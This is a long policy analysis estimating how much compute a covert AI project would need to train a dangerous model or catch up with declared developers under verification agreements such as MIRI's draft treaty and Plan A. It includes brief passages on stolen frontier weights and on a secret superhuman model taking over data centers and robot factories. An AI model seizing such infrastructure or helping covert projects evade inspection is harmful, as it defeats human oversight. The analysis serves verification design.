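The original table mislabels 67%, 47% and 14% as the fraction of algorithmic and data progress "defended". Its totals are correct only if these are the fractions leaked. If the label were right, the totals would be about 22%, 27% and 43%, and the strictest regime would leak the most. The three numbers come from the AI Futures Project's separate estimates of algorithmic leakage, where they are labeled as leaked.

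The numbers are rough guesses, and the project says it lacks security expertise. The even split between algorithms and compute fits Plan A poorly, because most progress under Plan A is meant to come from additional compute. If algorithms and data accounted for only 20% of progress, the usable share under total transparency would fall from 38% to about 21%.

The average also combines two very different outcomes. If 10% means a one-in-ten chance that a frontier model is stolen, a hidden effort would usually get about a third of the progress, from published methods alone. One time in ten, it would get nearly all the progress up to the date of the theft, because the stolen model would already benefit from the methods used to train it.

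A 38% share of progress is different from a 38% share of compute. If progress means growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and declared developers improve a hundredfold, leakage of 38% would multiply a hidden effort's effective compute by about six. Leakage of 7% would multiply it by 1.4.

### The dispute over publishing research

Supporters argue that publication weakens the incentive to race, because a company that must immediately share a new method gains little by finding it first. The AI Futures Project expects this to reduce investment in risky designs, such as models whose reasoning people cannot read, because companies would no longer fear that a rival was secretly developing one.

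Publication could also make rules easier to write and enforce. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a member of METR's staff describes assessing AI companies through questionnaires. Each question needed an obvious connection to a particular risk, and the companies could redact what they had shared, so METR had little chance of finding problems it had not thought of. If research were public, outsiders, including rival companies' researchers, could look for problems themselves. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

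Publication also gives hidden efforts the same methods as everyone else, while they keep their own discoveries secret. The argument about incentives works for companies that compete for customers, but a state seeking a secret lead would find cheating more rewarding if everyone else published. The AI Futures Project accepts that methods would reach hidden efforts, but considers bad regulation a greater danger. It wants to limit the damage from sharing methods by slowing algorithmic progress and relying on compute, which inspectors can guard more easily.

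Some critics of Plan A want to restrict publication instead. They fear that researchers who communicate freely will find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that nobody could withdraw the method once it was public. Secrecy would keep such a method from small groups. It would do less to stop the United States and China from using one if each had inspectors in the other's laboratories, because both governments would learn the method and could use it in secret.

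The disagreement depends largely on whether such a method exists and whether small experiments could reveal it. If both are true, publishing the method could make any compute threshold useless. If methods improve gradually and help mostly at large scale, publication lowers the threshold by a factor that analysts can estimate. Either way, whoever sets the threshold should assume that a hidden effort knows everything declared developers have published.

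### Three starting positions

Three starting positions cover most of the range. Each includes the assets of the one before it, and all assume a competent team so that staff differences do not distort the comparison.

| Starting position | What the effort has | What it must still pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge only | Published methods and public data, but no capable model | Experiments to fill in unpublished details, data generation, a full training run |
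| Recent open-weight model | Also a model about four to seven months behind the frontier | Running and post-training that model, rebuilding its data, training any successor |
| Copy of a frontier model able to do AI research | Also current frontier weights and the labor they can supply | Running the AI researchers, their experiments, training any successor |

An effort that starts with only public knowledge is an artificial case today, because anyone can download a capable model. The case still gives an upper limit on the compute an effort needs, and it would become more realistic if companies stopped publishing weights and existing models became obsolete.

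The sensible minimum assumption is that any hidden effort has a recent open-weight model. If a state or company had a frontier model before the agreement, or could steal one, it makes sense to assume its effort starts with a copy of that model. Scher's 28 candidate measures for verifying research restrictions include preventing the spread of models able to do AI research, which would help keep other parties from getting a frontier model.

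For the same outcome and the same deadline, the thresholds must satisfy

C*(frontier copy) ≤ C*(open-weight model) ≤ C*(public knowledge).

Compute thresholds might therefore have to differ between parties, unlike the IAEA's significant quantities, which are the same for every state. A state whose companies had frontier models when it signed could have kept a copy even if it deleted the models it declared. Unless inspectors can rule that out, the lowest of the three thresholds should apply to that state.

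## Estimating the compute needed to train a dangerous successor

An estimate for this outcome starts from a model that already exists. The analyst names the capability that would make a successor dangerous and finds the training compute of the nearest known model. That figure then needs adjusting for the extra capability, for better algorithms, and for the experiments and failed runs that surround a final run:

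project compute = reference run × capability step × overhead ÷ algorithmic gain

Dividing the result by 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP converts it into H100e-years, at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Naming the capability

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody has built such a system, so there is no past training run on which to base a compute estimate. AI that can do AI research without human help is an earlier milestone, and probably a better one for inspectors, because it could produce more capable successors. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, nobody knows how much compute either would take.

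Developers usually use scaling laws to forecast the results of a large training run from smaller ones. A scaling law is an empirical relationship between training compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. MIRI argues that scaling laws don't help much here because a given loss doesn't correspond to any known level of ability at AI research, and because the laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same.

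MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late, whereas they can calculate training compute in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it to select models for closer examination rather than to decide which safeguards apply. Inspectors cannot examine a hidden model, however, so assessing a hidden effort means relying on the compute estimate more than Heim and Koessler recommend.

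### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set this limit below the level at which they expect danger from 2025 algorithms, to leave some room for the algorithms to improve. The ban would have ruled out several models close to the frontier in August 2025: DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. It also accepts that the limit is a gamble, because someone might be able to train superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods that exist when the agreement begins.

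A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to the post-training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. States cannot stop people from running these models, but Scher and colleagues think states can stop people from substantially modifying them.

It is hard to tell whether 10^23 is low enough, because post-training can add a great deal of capability to an unchanged base model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4.5 had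 a clearly better loss than any of them but scored only 137. OpenAI has not published how much compute the reinforcement learning took, so outsiders cannot tell whether a limit of 10^23 would have prevented these gains. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes more generally that reasoning training and pretraining give different returns in capability for the same compute.

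Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an official list. Scher and colleagues consider models trained with 10^22 FLOP harmless so far, and hobbyists are unlikely to reach that level by accident. Monitoring the runs above it would also show the authorities how fast algorithms were improving despite the research ban.

The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals owned one. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilization, so the cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The cluster limit therefore makes an illegal full training run slow, but on the same assumptions 16 chips would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might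 have to come down, for example to 8 H100e.

### How other proposals compare

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in four proposals. Besides the MIRI draft, it covers *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). Two of these also limit cluster speed, which converts to H100e at 10^15 FLOP per second per chip.

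| Proposal | Banned training run | Run needing a license or monitoring | Banned cluster | Cluster needing a license or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | above 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e |

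The lowest ban corresponds to about 80 H100e-years and the highest to about 80,000. The cluster limits determine how long a violator would need to reach a banned total on a cluster of permitted size. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, performing 10^27 FLOP would take about eight years on 10,000 H100e, the most that Miotti and colleagues would allow, and less than ten months on Aguirre's maximum of 100,000 H100e. Both proposals ban a training run of this size, but the lower cluster limit leaves far more time to notice it.

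### The argument over 16 chips

In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, one critic argued that the limit of 16 chips was too strict. The critic took the largest training runs of the time, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and calculated how long they would take on 16 H100s at 50% utilization:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 1,981 years

The critic reasoned that training runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so an agreement could safely permit anything well short of them. If a permitted cluster had to need at least 50 years to reach the frontier, assuming methods improved tenfold in the meantime, clusters of about 64 H100s would be acceptable.

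A co-author of the draft replied that the disagreement came mostly from the target. The draft tries to keep people from reaching 10^24 FLOP, which is 1/500 of the critic's figure. The co-author also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of each chip. These two changes account for the whole difference, since 1,981 years divided by 2 and then by 500 is about two years, the figure in the draft.

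The critic has a point about hardware. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, which a commenter in the exchange noted is too little for a frontier training run at any speed. The argument from past safety is weaker, because companies have trained and released frontier models under some supervision, and a secret project might use an equally capable model very differently. The assumption about algorithms is weaker still. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so a tenfold improvement would take about two years rather than fifty.

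### Anthropic's disclosure about 10^26 FLOP

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders had to guess at the size of frontier runs in 2026. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that "Most of the Claude models we released this year" had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many had used considerably less. The forum user backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

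The statement doesn't cover every model that matters here, because "most" allows for exceptions and "released" excludes the models that Anthropic uses only internally. 机器之心 reports that the company had three unreleased models between August and November 2026. The strongest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model.

The strongest released models may well be among the exceptions. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that the wording is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP, based on how much compute Anthropic had. These are outsiders' inferences, but together with the word "most" they are reason to treat 10^26 FLOP as the compute needed to train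 a model somewhat below the best of 2026. McCandlish also did not specify a number format, so the hardware required is uncertain by a factor of two.

Before the disclosure, an inspector might have used the critic's figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 40,000 H100e-years. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 H100e-years. The table shows how long clusters of three sizes would need for the final run alone, again assuming 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

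| Training run | 16 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 1 month | 14 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 500 years | 10 months | 6 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2,500 years | 4 years | 1 month |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5,000 years | 8 years | 2 months |

The disclosure matters most for efforts of around 10,000 H100e. A project of that size would have needed four years to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the result would probably have been obsolete by then. It can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten months, or five months with 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 16 chips is still far too slow with present methods. For an effort with 500,000 H100e, a little over half of what OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025, the final run was not the main obstacle even at the larger figure.

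backslashN called the news very bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A, for example, would make algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another participant concluded that covert projects must be easier than Plan A's authors had modeled, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov thought the damage depended on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient. Reproducing Fable 5 would then still take 10^26 FLOP, and a model at the level of Fable 5.2 would take more.

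Nesov's answer is the better guide to the threshold, because the disclosure contains little information about the most capable models. But it is only partly reassuring, because McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected it to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research, even without much larger training runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer could eventually stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

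The disclosure also bears on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. A hidden effort would need about 800 H100e-years to reach that threshold, which 10,000 chips can supply in a month.

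### From one training run to a whole project

According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI development because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A hidden effort therefore needs compute for at least some of this work as well as for its final training run.

Denain and Wu's estimates of the share of costs that went to final training runs at MiniMax and OpenAI imply that total costs were about 4 to 10 times those of the final runs. The multiple may be higher at a leading developer today. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around $1 million, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million at the same rate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to You. If 60% of that went to research, it would have paid for about 60 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

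Even an effort that inherits working methods needs pilot runs, and a single failed attempt at full scale would double the compute used for the final run. Twice the final run's compute is therefore a reasonable minimum for the whole project, though there is no published data on such a project to confirm it.

Reinforcement learning can also make the conversion from FLOP to chips misleading. Anthropic's figure already includes the reinforcement learning calculations, but chips perform them less efficiently than the rest of training. Suppose reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of a 10^26 FLOP run and achieves 5% utilization, while the rest achieves 40%. The reinforcement learning would take 12,800 H100e-years and the rest 6,400, for a total of 19,200, compared with 8,000 if the whole run achieved 40%.

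Three cases show how much the inputs matter. In the low case, a model as capable as the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is already dangerous in the wrong hands, and the effort inherits the methods for training it. The middle case starts from the figure Nesov supposes for Fable 5 and adds one generation. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times that figure, so the capability step is 5. The high case starts from Greenblatt's guess for Mythos, and in it the effort must do its own research, with no help from newer methods.

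| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run | 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Capability step | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Algorithmic gain since the reference run | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Final run | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Overhead | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Whole project | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Hardware | 16,000 H100e-years | 160,000 H100e-years | 4 million H100e-years |
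| Time with 10,000 H100e | 19 months | 16 years | 400 years |
| Time with 500,000 H100e | 12 days | 4 months | 8 years |

The highest estimate is 250 times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from judgments that more data about chips would not settle. The high case describes a project about as large as a leading AI company, so it is not a useful threshold for smaller projects. If inspectors follow the IAEA and set the threshold at the smallest amount of compute they cannot rule out as sufficient, they should use the low case. The threshold for a one-year project is then about 16,000 H100e, or 8,000 if the project trains in 8-bit arithmetic.

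The times for 500,000 H100e are too short in the low case, because researchers need the results of some experiments before starting others. The estimates also all assume a new training run. An effort that already has frontier weights might produce something more dangerous through post-training alone, which could need much less compute than the low case suggests. There is no comparable reference figure for that approach.

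### How fast the threshold falls

All these figures apply to the methods of late 2026. If algorithms improve at a constant rate, the compute needed for a fixed capability after a time t is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

where C0 is the compute needed at the start and h is the halving time, the time in which the requirement falls by half. The threefold yearly decline that MIRI cites gives a halving time of 7.6 months, close to the eight months that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report.

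Recent progress may be faster. MIRI wrote that newer data showed a much faster trend but gave no number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, with the speedup starting in April 2024. If algorithmic progress sped up in proportion, the halving time would be about four months. This inference is loose because larger training runs also raise the index. Pretraining loss is no better a guide, since 机器之心 cites a METR analysis in which OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 without a similar acceleration in the capability index.

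Individual comparisons can suggest even shorter halving times. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute, which would imply a halving time below two months. But we can't tell from comparing two companies' models how much of the reduction came from better algorithms rather than better data, distillation or inefficient training of the earlier model.

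Restrictions on research would lengthen the halving time. In the model of software progress that Tadepalli uses, if worldwide research labor fell to 10% of its previous level while R&D compute stayed the same, progress would slow to 28% of its former speed, lengthening a halving time of 7.6 months to 27 months. If both inputs fell to 10%, the halving time would be 76 months. A cut to 10% is the mildest effect in Scher's speculative range for criminal penalties. Limits on compute alone would probably achieve less. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 pretraining innovations and concluded that compute caps were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

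The next table starts from a final run of 10^26 FLOP, or 8,000 H100e-years.

| Halving time | Assumption | Needed after 2 years | Needed after 5 years | Time until 16 H100e can do the run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Progress at twice the historical pace | 125 H100e-years | less than 1 H100e-year | 3 years |
| 7.6 months | Threefold decline each year | 900 H100e-years | 33 H100e-years | 6 years |
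| 27 months | Research labor cut to 10% | 4,300 H100e-years | 1,700 H100e-years | 20 years |
| 76 months | Labor and R&D compute both cut to 10% | 6,400 H100e-years | 4,600 H100e-years | 57 years |

The first row's five-year figure is too uncertain to take literally. A capable model has to store a great deal of knowledge, and some algorithmic improvements work only at large scale, so the decline in required compute may slow or stop well before one chip is enough. But AI that automates research could shorten the halving time during those years. Better hardware would further reduce the number of physical chips needed, but not the number of H100e.

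A patient effort can exploit the decline by waiting for better methods before it starts training. If a project would take Y years with present methods, waiting w years reduces the training time to Y × 2^(−w/h). The shortest total time, counting both the wait and the training, is

(1 + ln(kY)) ÷ k, where k = ln 2 ÷ h

and h is in years. (When kY is less than 1, waiting doesn't help.) Applied to the critic's 1,981 years on 16 H100s, the formula gives about eight years at the historical pace of progress: seven years of waiting and eleven months of training. With a halving time of 76 months, the total is 58 years. The middle case above, which takes 10,000 H100e 16 years with present methods, would take three and a half years at the historical pace and 14 years with the slower one.

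These calculations assume that the effort can obtain the improved methods, that the methods work on small clusters, and that the hardware has enough memory. Even so, the calculations weaken the critic's case for larger clusters unless the agreement also restricts research. An allowance of sixteen chips is safe for decades if methods barely improve, but perhaps for less than one decade if they improve faster.

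An absolute threshold therefore needs a schedule for lowering it. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council initially made up of the United States and China, either of which could block it. If the two governments left a limit unchanged for five years, it would be about 240 times too high at the historical pace of progress, and 1.7 times too high with a halving time of 76 months.

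## Estimating the compute needed to catch up with declared developers

The compute needed to train a model of fixed capability falls each year, but catching up with declared developers can take more each year, because their models improve while the hidden effort works. At the end of 2024, a hidden stock of 200,000 H100e would have nearly matched the 209,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic used in total. A year later, the same stock would have been about a sixth of Anthropic's. While declared developers keep growing, the compute needed to catch up is therefore better expressed as a share of their compute than as a fixed number of chips.

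### The catch-up condition

The distance between a hidden effort and the frontier is easiest to express in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the methods:

gap = frontier's effective compute ÷ hidden effort's effective compute

If a declared developer trains its best model with 20 times as much physical compute as the hidden effort can use, and its methods are 1.5 times as efficient, the gap is 30. The hidden effort has caught up when the gap reaches 1.

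Gains in effective compute multiply, so their logarithms add. If each term below is the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute, the gap narrows when

own progress + leakage > frontier progress

and the time until it closes is

years = log(gap) ÷ (own progress + leakage − frontier progress).

The hidden effort's own progress comes from extra chips and from discoveries that declared developers have not made or have not shared. If the hidden effort makes a discovery that declared developers also publish, that discovery counts only once.

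Suppose declared developers double their effective compute every year and 38% (the AI Futures Project's figure for total research transparency) of that progress leaks. The hidden effort must then multiply its own effective compute by more than 1.5 a year to stop falling behind. If only 7% leaks, the required factor rises to 1.9.

Some events change the gap once rather than every year. A hidden effort that steals a frontier model closes the gap that day, but the gap reopens if the effort can't keep up. A hidden effort can also devote most of its chips to one long training run, which a company with customers to serve would rarely do.

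### A frozen frontier

Under a halt, declared developers make no progress and have nothing new to leak, so any progress by the hidden effort narrows the gap. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, a member of the AI Futures Project imagined a secret project with 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. In that scenario, the project makes its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient between 2030 and 2040 and comes within a few years of fully automating AI research. In Plan A, where everyone else keeps advancing, a project of that size would gain little.

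A tenfold efficiency gain over ten years means that compute requirements halve every three years. With a hundredfold gain over the same period, they halve every 18 months. Historically, they have halved about every eight months, but slower progress seems reasonable for a small project working alone. A 25-fold gap would close in 14 years at the slower rate and 7 years at the faster one.

Another participant, who favored dismantling the chip industry, replied that GPUs probably break after about five years of use. If that is right and the project cannot replace them, 100,000 GPUs as fast as H100s can supply a total of 500,000 H100e-years of work. That is three times the middle estimate for training a dangerous successor, but only an eighth of the high one. A project with 10,000 such GPUs would get 50,000 H100e-years, enough only for the low estimate. A persistent effort can therefore eventually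 catch up with a frozen frontier only if it can renew its hardware or if its methods improve fast enough before the chips fail.

The two also disagreed about what catching up would be worth. The critic argued that in a world without much compute or many robots, the owner of a secret superhuman model would first have to build an industrial base, and others would see it being built. In Plan A, the same model might take over existing large data centers and robot factories. The AI Futures Project member did not think the comparison was obvious either way.

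Plan A also includes a freeze. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, declared developers stop advancing in the mid-2030s, when their AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on safety. A hidden effort that fell behind while the frontier was growing would then start to catch up again. The post gives this as one reason to finish the safety work within a decade or so.

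### A growing frontier

A hidden effort with a fixed stock of chips will not keep up with declared developers who keep adding chips if it relies on published methods alone. The next table starts from a gap of 25 and assumes that the hidden effort never gets more chips, that its own discoveries make its methods 10 or 100 times as efficient per decade, as in the example above, and that two thirds of declared developers' algorithmic progress leaks.

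| Declared developers | Hidden effort gains 10 times per decade | Hidden effort gains 100 times per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | Gap closes in 14 years | Gap closes in 7 years |
| Compute grows 1.5 times a year, methods 1.2 times | Gap reaches about 260 after ten years | Gap stays at about 25 |
| Compute grows 2.6 times a year, methods 3 times | Gap triples every year | Gap grows 2.4 times every year |

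The bottom row is close to recent rates, and a small secret effort could not plausibly do enough research to offset them. In the middle row, the outcome depends on how productive the hidden researchers are, which is much harder to know than how many chips they have.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper on US chip export controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, made a similar argument about China. It said China could already assemble clusters of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest US training clusters at the time, and might follow as US companies moved to 300,000 or 500,000. But it projected that a single frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030, and that a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips would then no longer be enough.

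Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that the compute needed to train a frontier model has risen more slowly than CSIS expected. Companies' total compute has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rose from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025. A hidden effort has to match only the frontier's training runs and the research behind them, so a threshold tied to companies' total chip counts might rise too quickly.

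### The AI Futures Project's estimates

In one branch of *AI 2040*, China runs a secret AI project during Plan A with about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them in AI research. This world total is in line with current trends, since 30 to 45 million H100e at the end of 2026 would become 200 to 300 million two years later if the stock grew 2.6 times a year. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, written for an earlier scenario, projected 100 million by December 2027 and growth of 2.25 times a year, which gives about 225 million a year later.

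One reader asked why the secret project should need more than ten years to do one year of work, particularly when declared developers publish their methods. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, and without it companies would have built superintelligence in 2031, yet the secret project seems to need until about 2044. An author answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the secret project has far less of it. Plan A also relies more on added compute than on better algorithms, so that less of its progress can leak.

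The answer is right about the direction of the effect, but the size depends on the model. If progress were proportional to compute, 500,000 H100e would take 200 years to do what 100 million do in one. The scenario's 14 years is close to the square root of 200, so its dates are roughly what one would get if a project with a hundredth of the research compute, including whatever leaks to it, advanced at a tenth of the speed. A somewhat more generous assumption would bring the project's success forward into the 2030s.

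The 500,000 H100e in the story is also well below the AI Futures Project's central estimate of what China could divert. Its supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a commenter under *Additional research for Plan A*, gives a median of 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for later detection, and an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent diversion a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side of Plan A competently. Elsewhere, an author puts the median at roughly 0.5% of world compute.

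These figures are consistent if they refer to different dates, which is plausible because the deal starts during 2029. If 1.5 million H100e is 0.5% of the world stock, that stock is 300 million, and growth of 2.25 to 2.6 times a year would take it from 200 million to 300 million in five or six months. The 500,000 H100e happens to be 0.5% of the compute in AI research at the start of 2029, but it is only 0.25% of all compute then and 0.17% of the 300 million stock.

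Astral Codex Ten's summary of Plan A says that the deal's inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and then treats the remaining 1.5% as a share of China's chips. In a podcast episode about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare. The table converts the main figures, assuming a world stock of 300 million H100e and a Chinese share of 10%, Epoch AI's estimate for compute deployed since 2022.

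| Figure | Denominator | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17% (the story's secret project) | World compute | 500,000 |
| 0.5% (median estimate) | World compute | 1.5 million |
| 0.1% to 1.4% (80% interval) | World compute | 300,000 to 4.2 million |
| 1.5% (untraced chips) | World compute | 4.5 million |
| 1.5% (untraced chips) | China's compute | 450,000 |

So the same 1.5% can mean a project smaller than the one in the story or one three times the median. The untraced chips may also not all be in one place or under one government's control, so the larger figure is better read as an upper limit than as the expected size of a hidden effort. If China has a 10% share, it would have to divert a twentieth of all its AI compute to reach the median estimate.

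One author estimates a risk of about 20% that, during Plan A, a secret project overtakes the declared developers or is on track to do so and forces them to speed up. The same author cites a colleague's estimate of about 50% that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and considers the two outcomes about equally bad. The 20% is an overall judgment that includes whether either government would try, which the author thinks may be unlikely, so it is not the chance that a project of 500,000 H100e succeeds.

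The world stock is the best supported of these inputs, since it extends a measured trend. The even split between research and other uses resembles what leading companies do today, though an agreement could change it. The estimates of how many chips China could divert, how much progress would leak and how quickly a small project would advance all rest on judgment. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. They have studied a possible American project less closely, but think it could divert a similar amount.

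### DeepSeek and other trailing developers

Companies that trail the frontier today offer a rough check on these models. They have much less compute than the leaders and have used others' work to keep up, although, unlike a hidden project, they operate openly and can buy more chips.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, compared with 5–10% for OpenAI and about 15% for Google. The project's compute forecast starts from a world stock of about 10 million H100e in March 2025, so DeepSeek's share would have been at most about 100,000 H100e. The AI Futures Project still expected China to be only three to six months behind, partly because a country with less compute can compensate by concentrating its chips in one project. CSIS agrees that the compute in a country's best-equipped laboratory matters more than the national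 total.

Estimates of the actual lag vary. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, used ratings from head-to-head comparisons to put Chinese models three to six months behind in May 2025. *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题*, from the Chinese business column 巨潮WAVE (2026), cites research that placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Chinese companies were narrowing the gap by being more efficient. Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that their models might fall as much as nine months behind. Raschka's figure for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro in December was only 93 days. These sources measure different models in different ways, so they don't establish a trend, but every figure given is below a year.

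A lag in time can be converted into a gap in effective compute:

gap = (yearly growth of the frontier)^(lag in years)

If physical compute grows 2.6 times and methods improve threefold each year, the frontier's effective compute grows 7.8 times a year. The frontier then has 1.7 times the effective compute of a developer three months behind, and 3.9 times that of a developer eight months behind. OpenAI had perhaps 5 to 10 times as much physical compute as DeepSeek, so DeepSeek was closer to the frontier than its hardware alone would predict. This may be partly because a company with fewer customers can devote more of its chips to research.

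The rest has to come from better use of compute or from other developers' work. Published research clearly matters, since OpenAI and Anthropic themselves built on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers had made public. For Chinese companies, the dispute is mostly about distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply their training data. The committee was arguing for penalties on such extraction, but 巨潮WAVE, writing for Chinese readers, also says that companies such as DeepSeek depend on distillation to reduce costs because they lack high-end chips.

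Osmonbekov reports that US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models (distillation), but analysts did not consider this the only explanation for their progress. Hardware is another channel. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* notes that DeepSeek trained its models on US-designed chips. Neither source measures how much of the progress came from distillation, so each channel's contribution remains unknown.

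Today's lags also understate how long a hidden effort would trail under a slowdown. At the current pace, a follower six months behind has a 2.8-fold gap in effective compute. If the frontier's effective compute grew only 1.8 times a year, as in the middle row of the earlier table, a hidden effort with the same gap would be 21 months behind, because declared developers would take that long to advance by a factor of 2.8.

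### Whether following costs less than leading

Matching a level that another developer has already reached clearly takes less compute than reaching it first. GPT-5 used an estimated eleven times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. Six months of better methods at the historical rate would explain only a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of more than six could come from distillation and better data, but also from errors in the estimates or faster progress than the historical rate.

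Followers may save even more compute on research. GPT-5 and the research behind it might have taken about 55,000 H100e-years, compared with about 460 for Moonshot's final run for Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot's ratio of other research compute to final-run compute was similar to that of MiniMax or Z.ai, its total would have been about 2,000 to 3,700 H100e-years, and GPT-5 would have taken 15 to 27 times as much. This comparison is loose because a company's research supports several models and nobody has published Moonshot's total.

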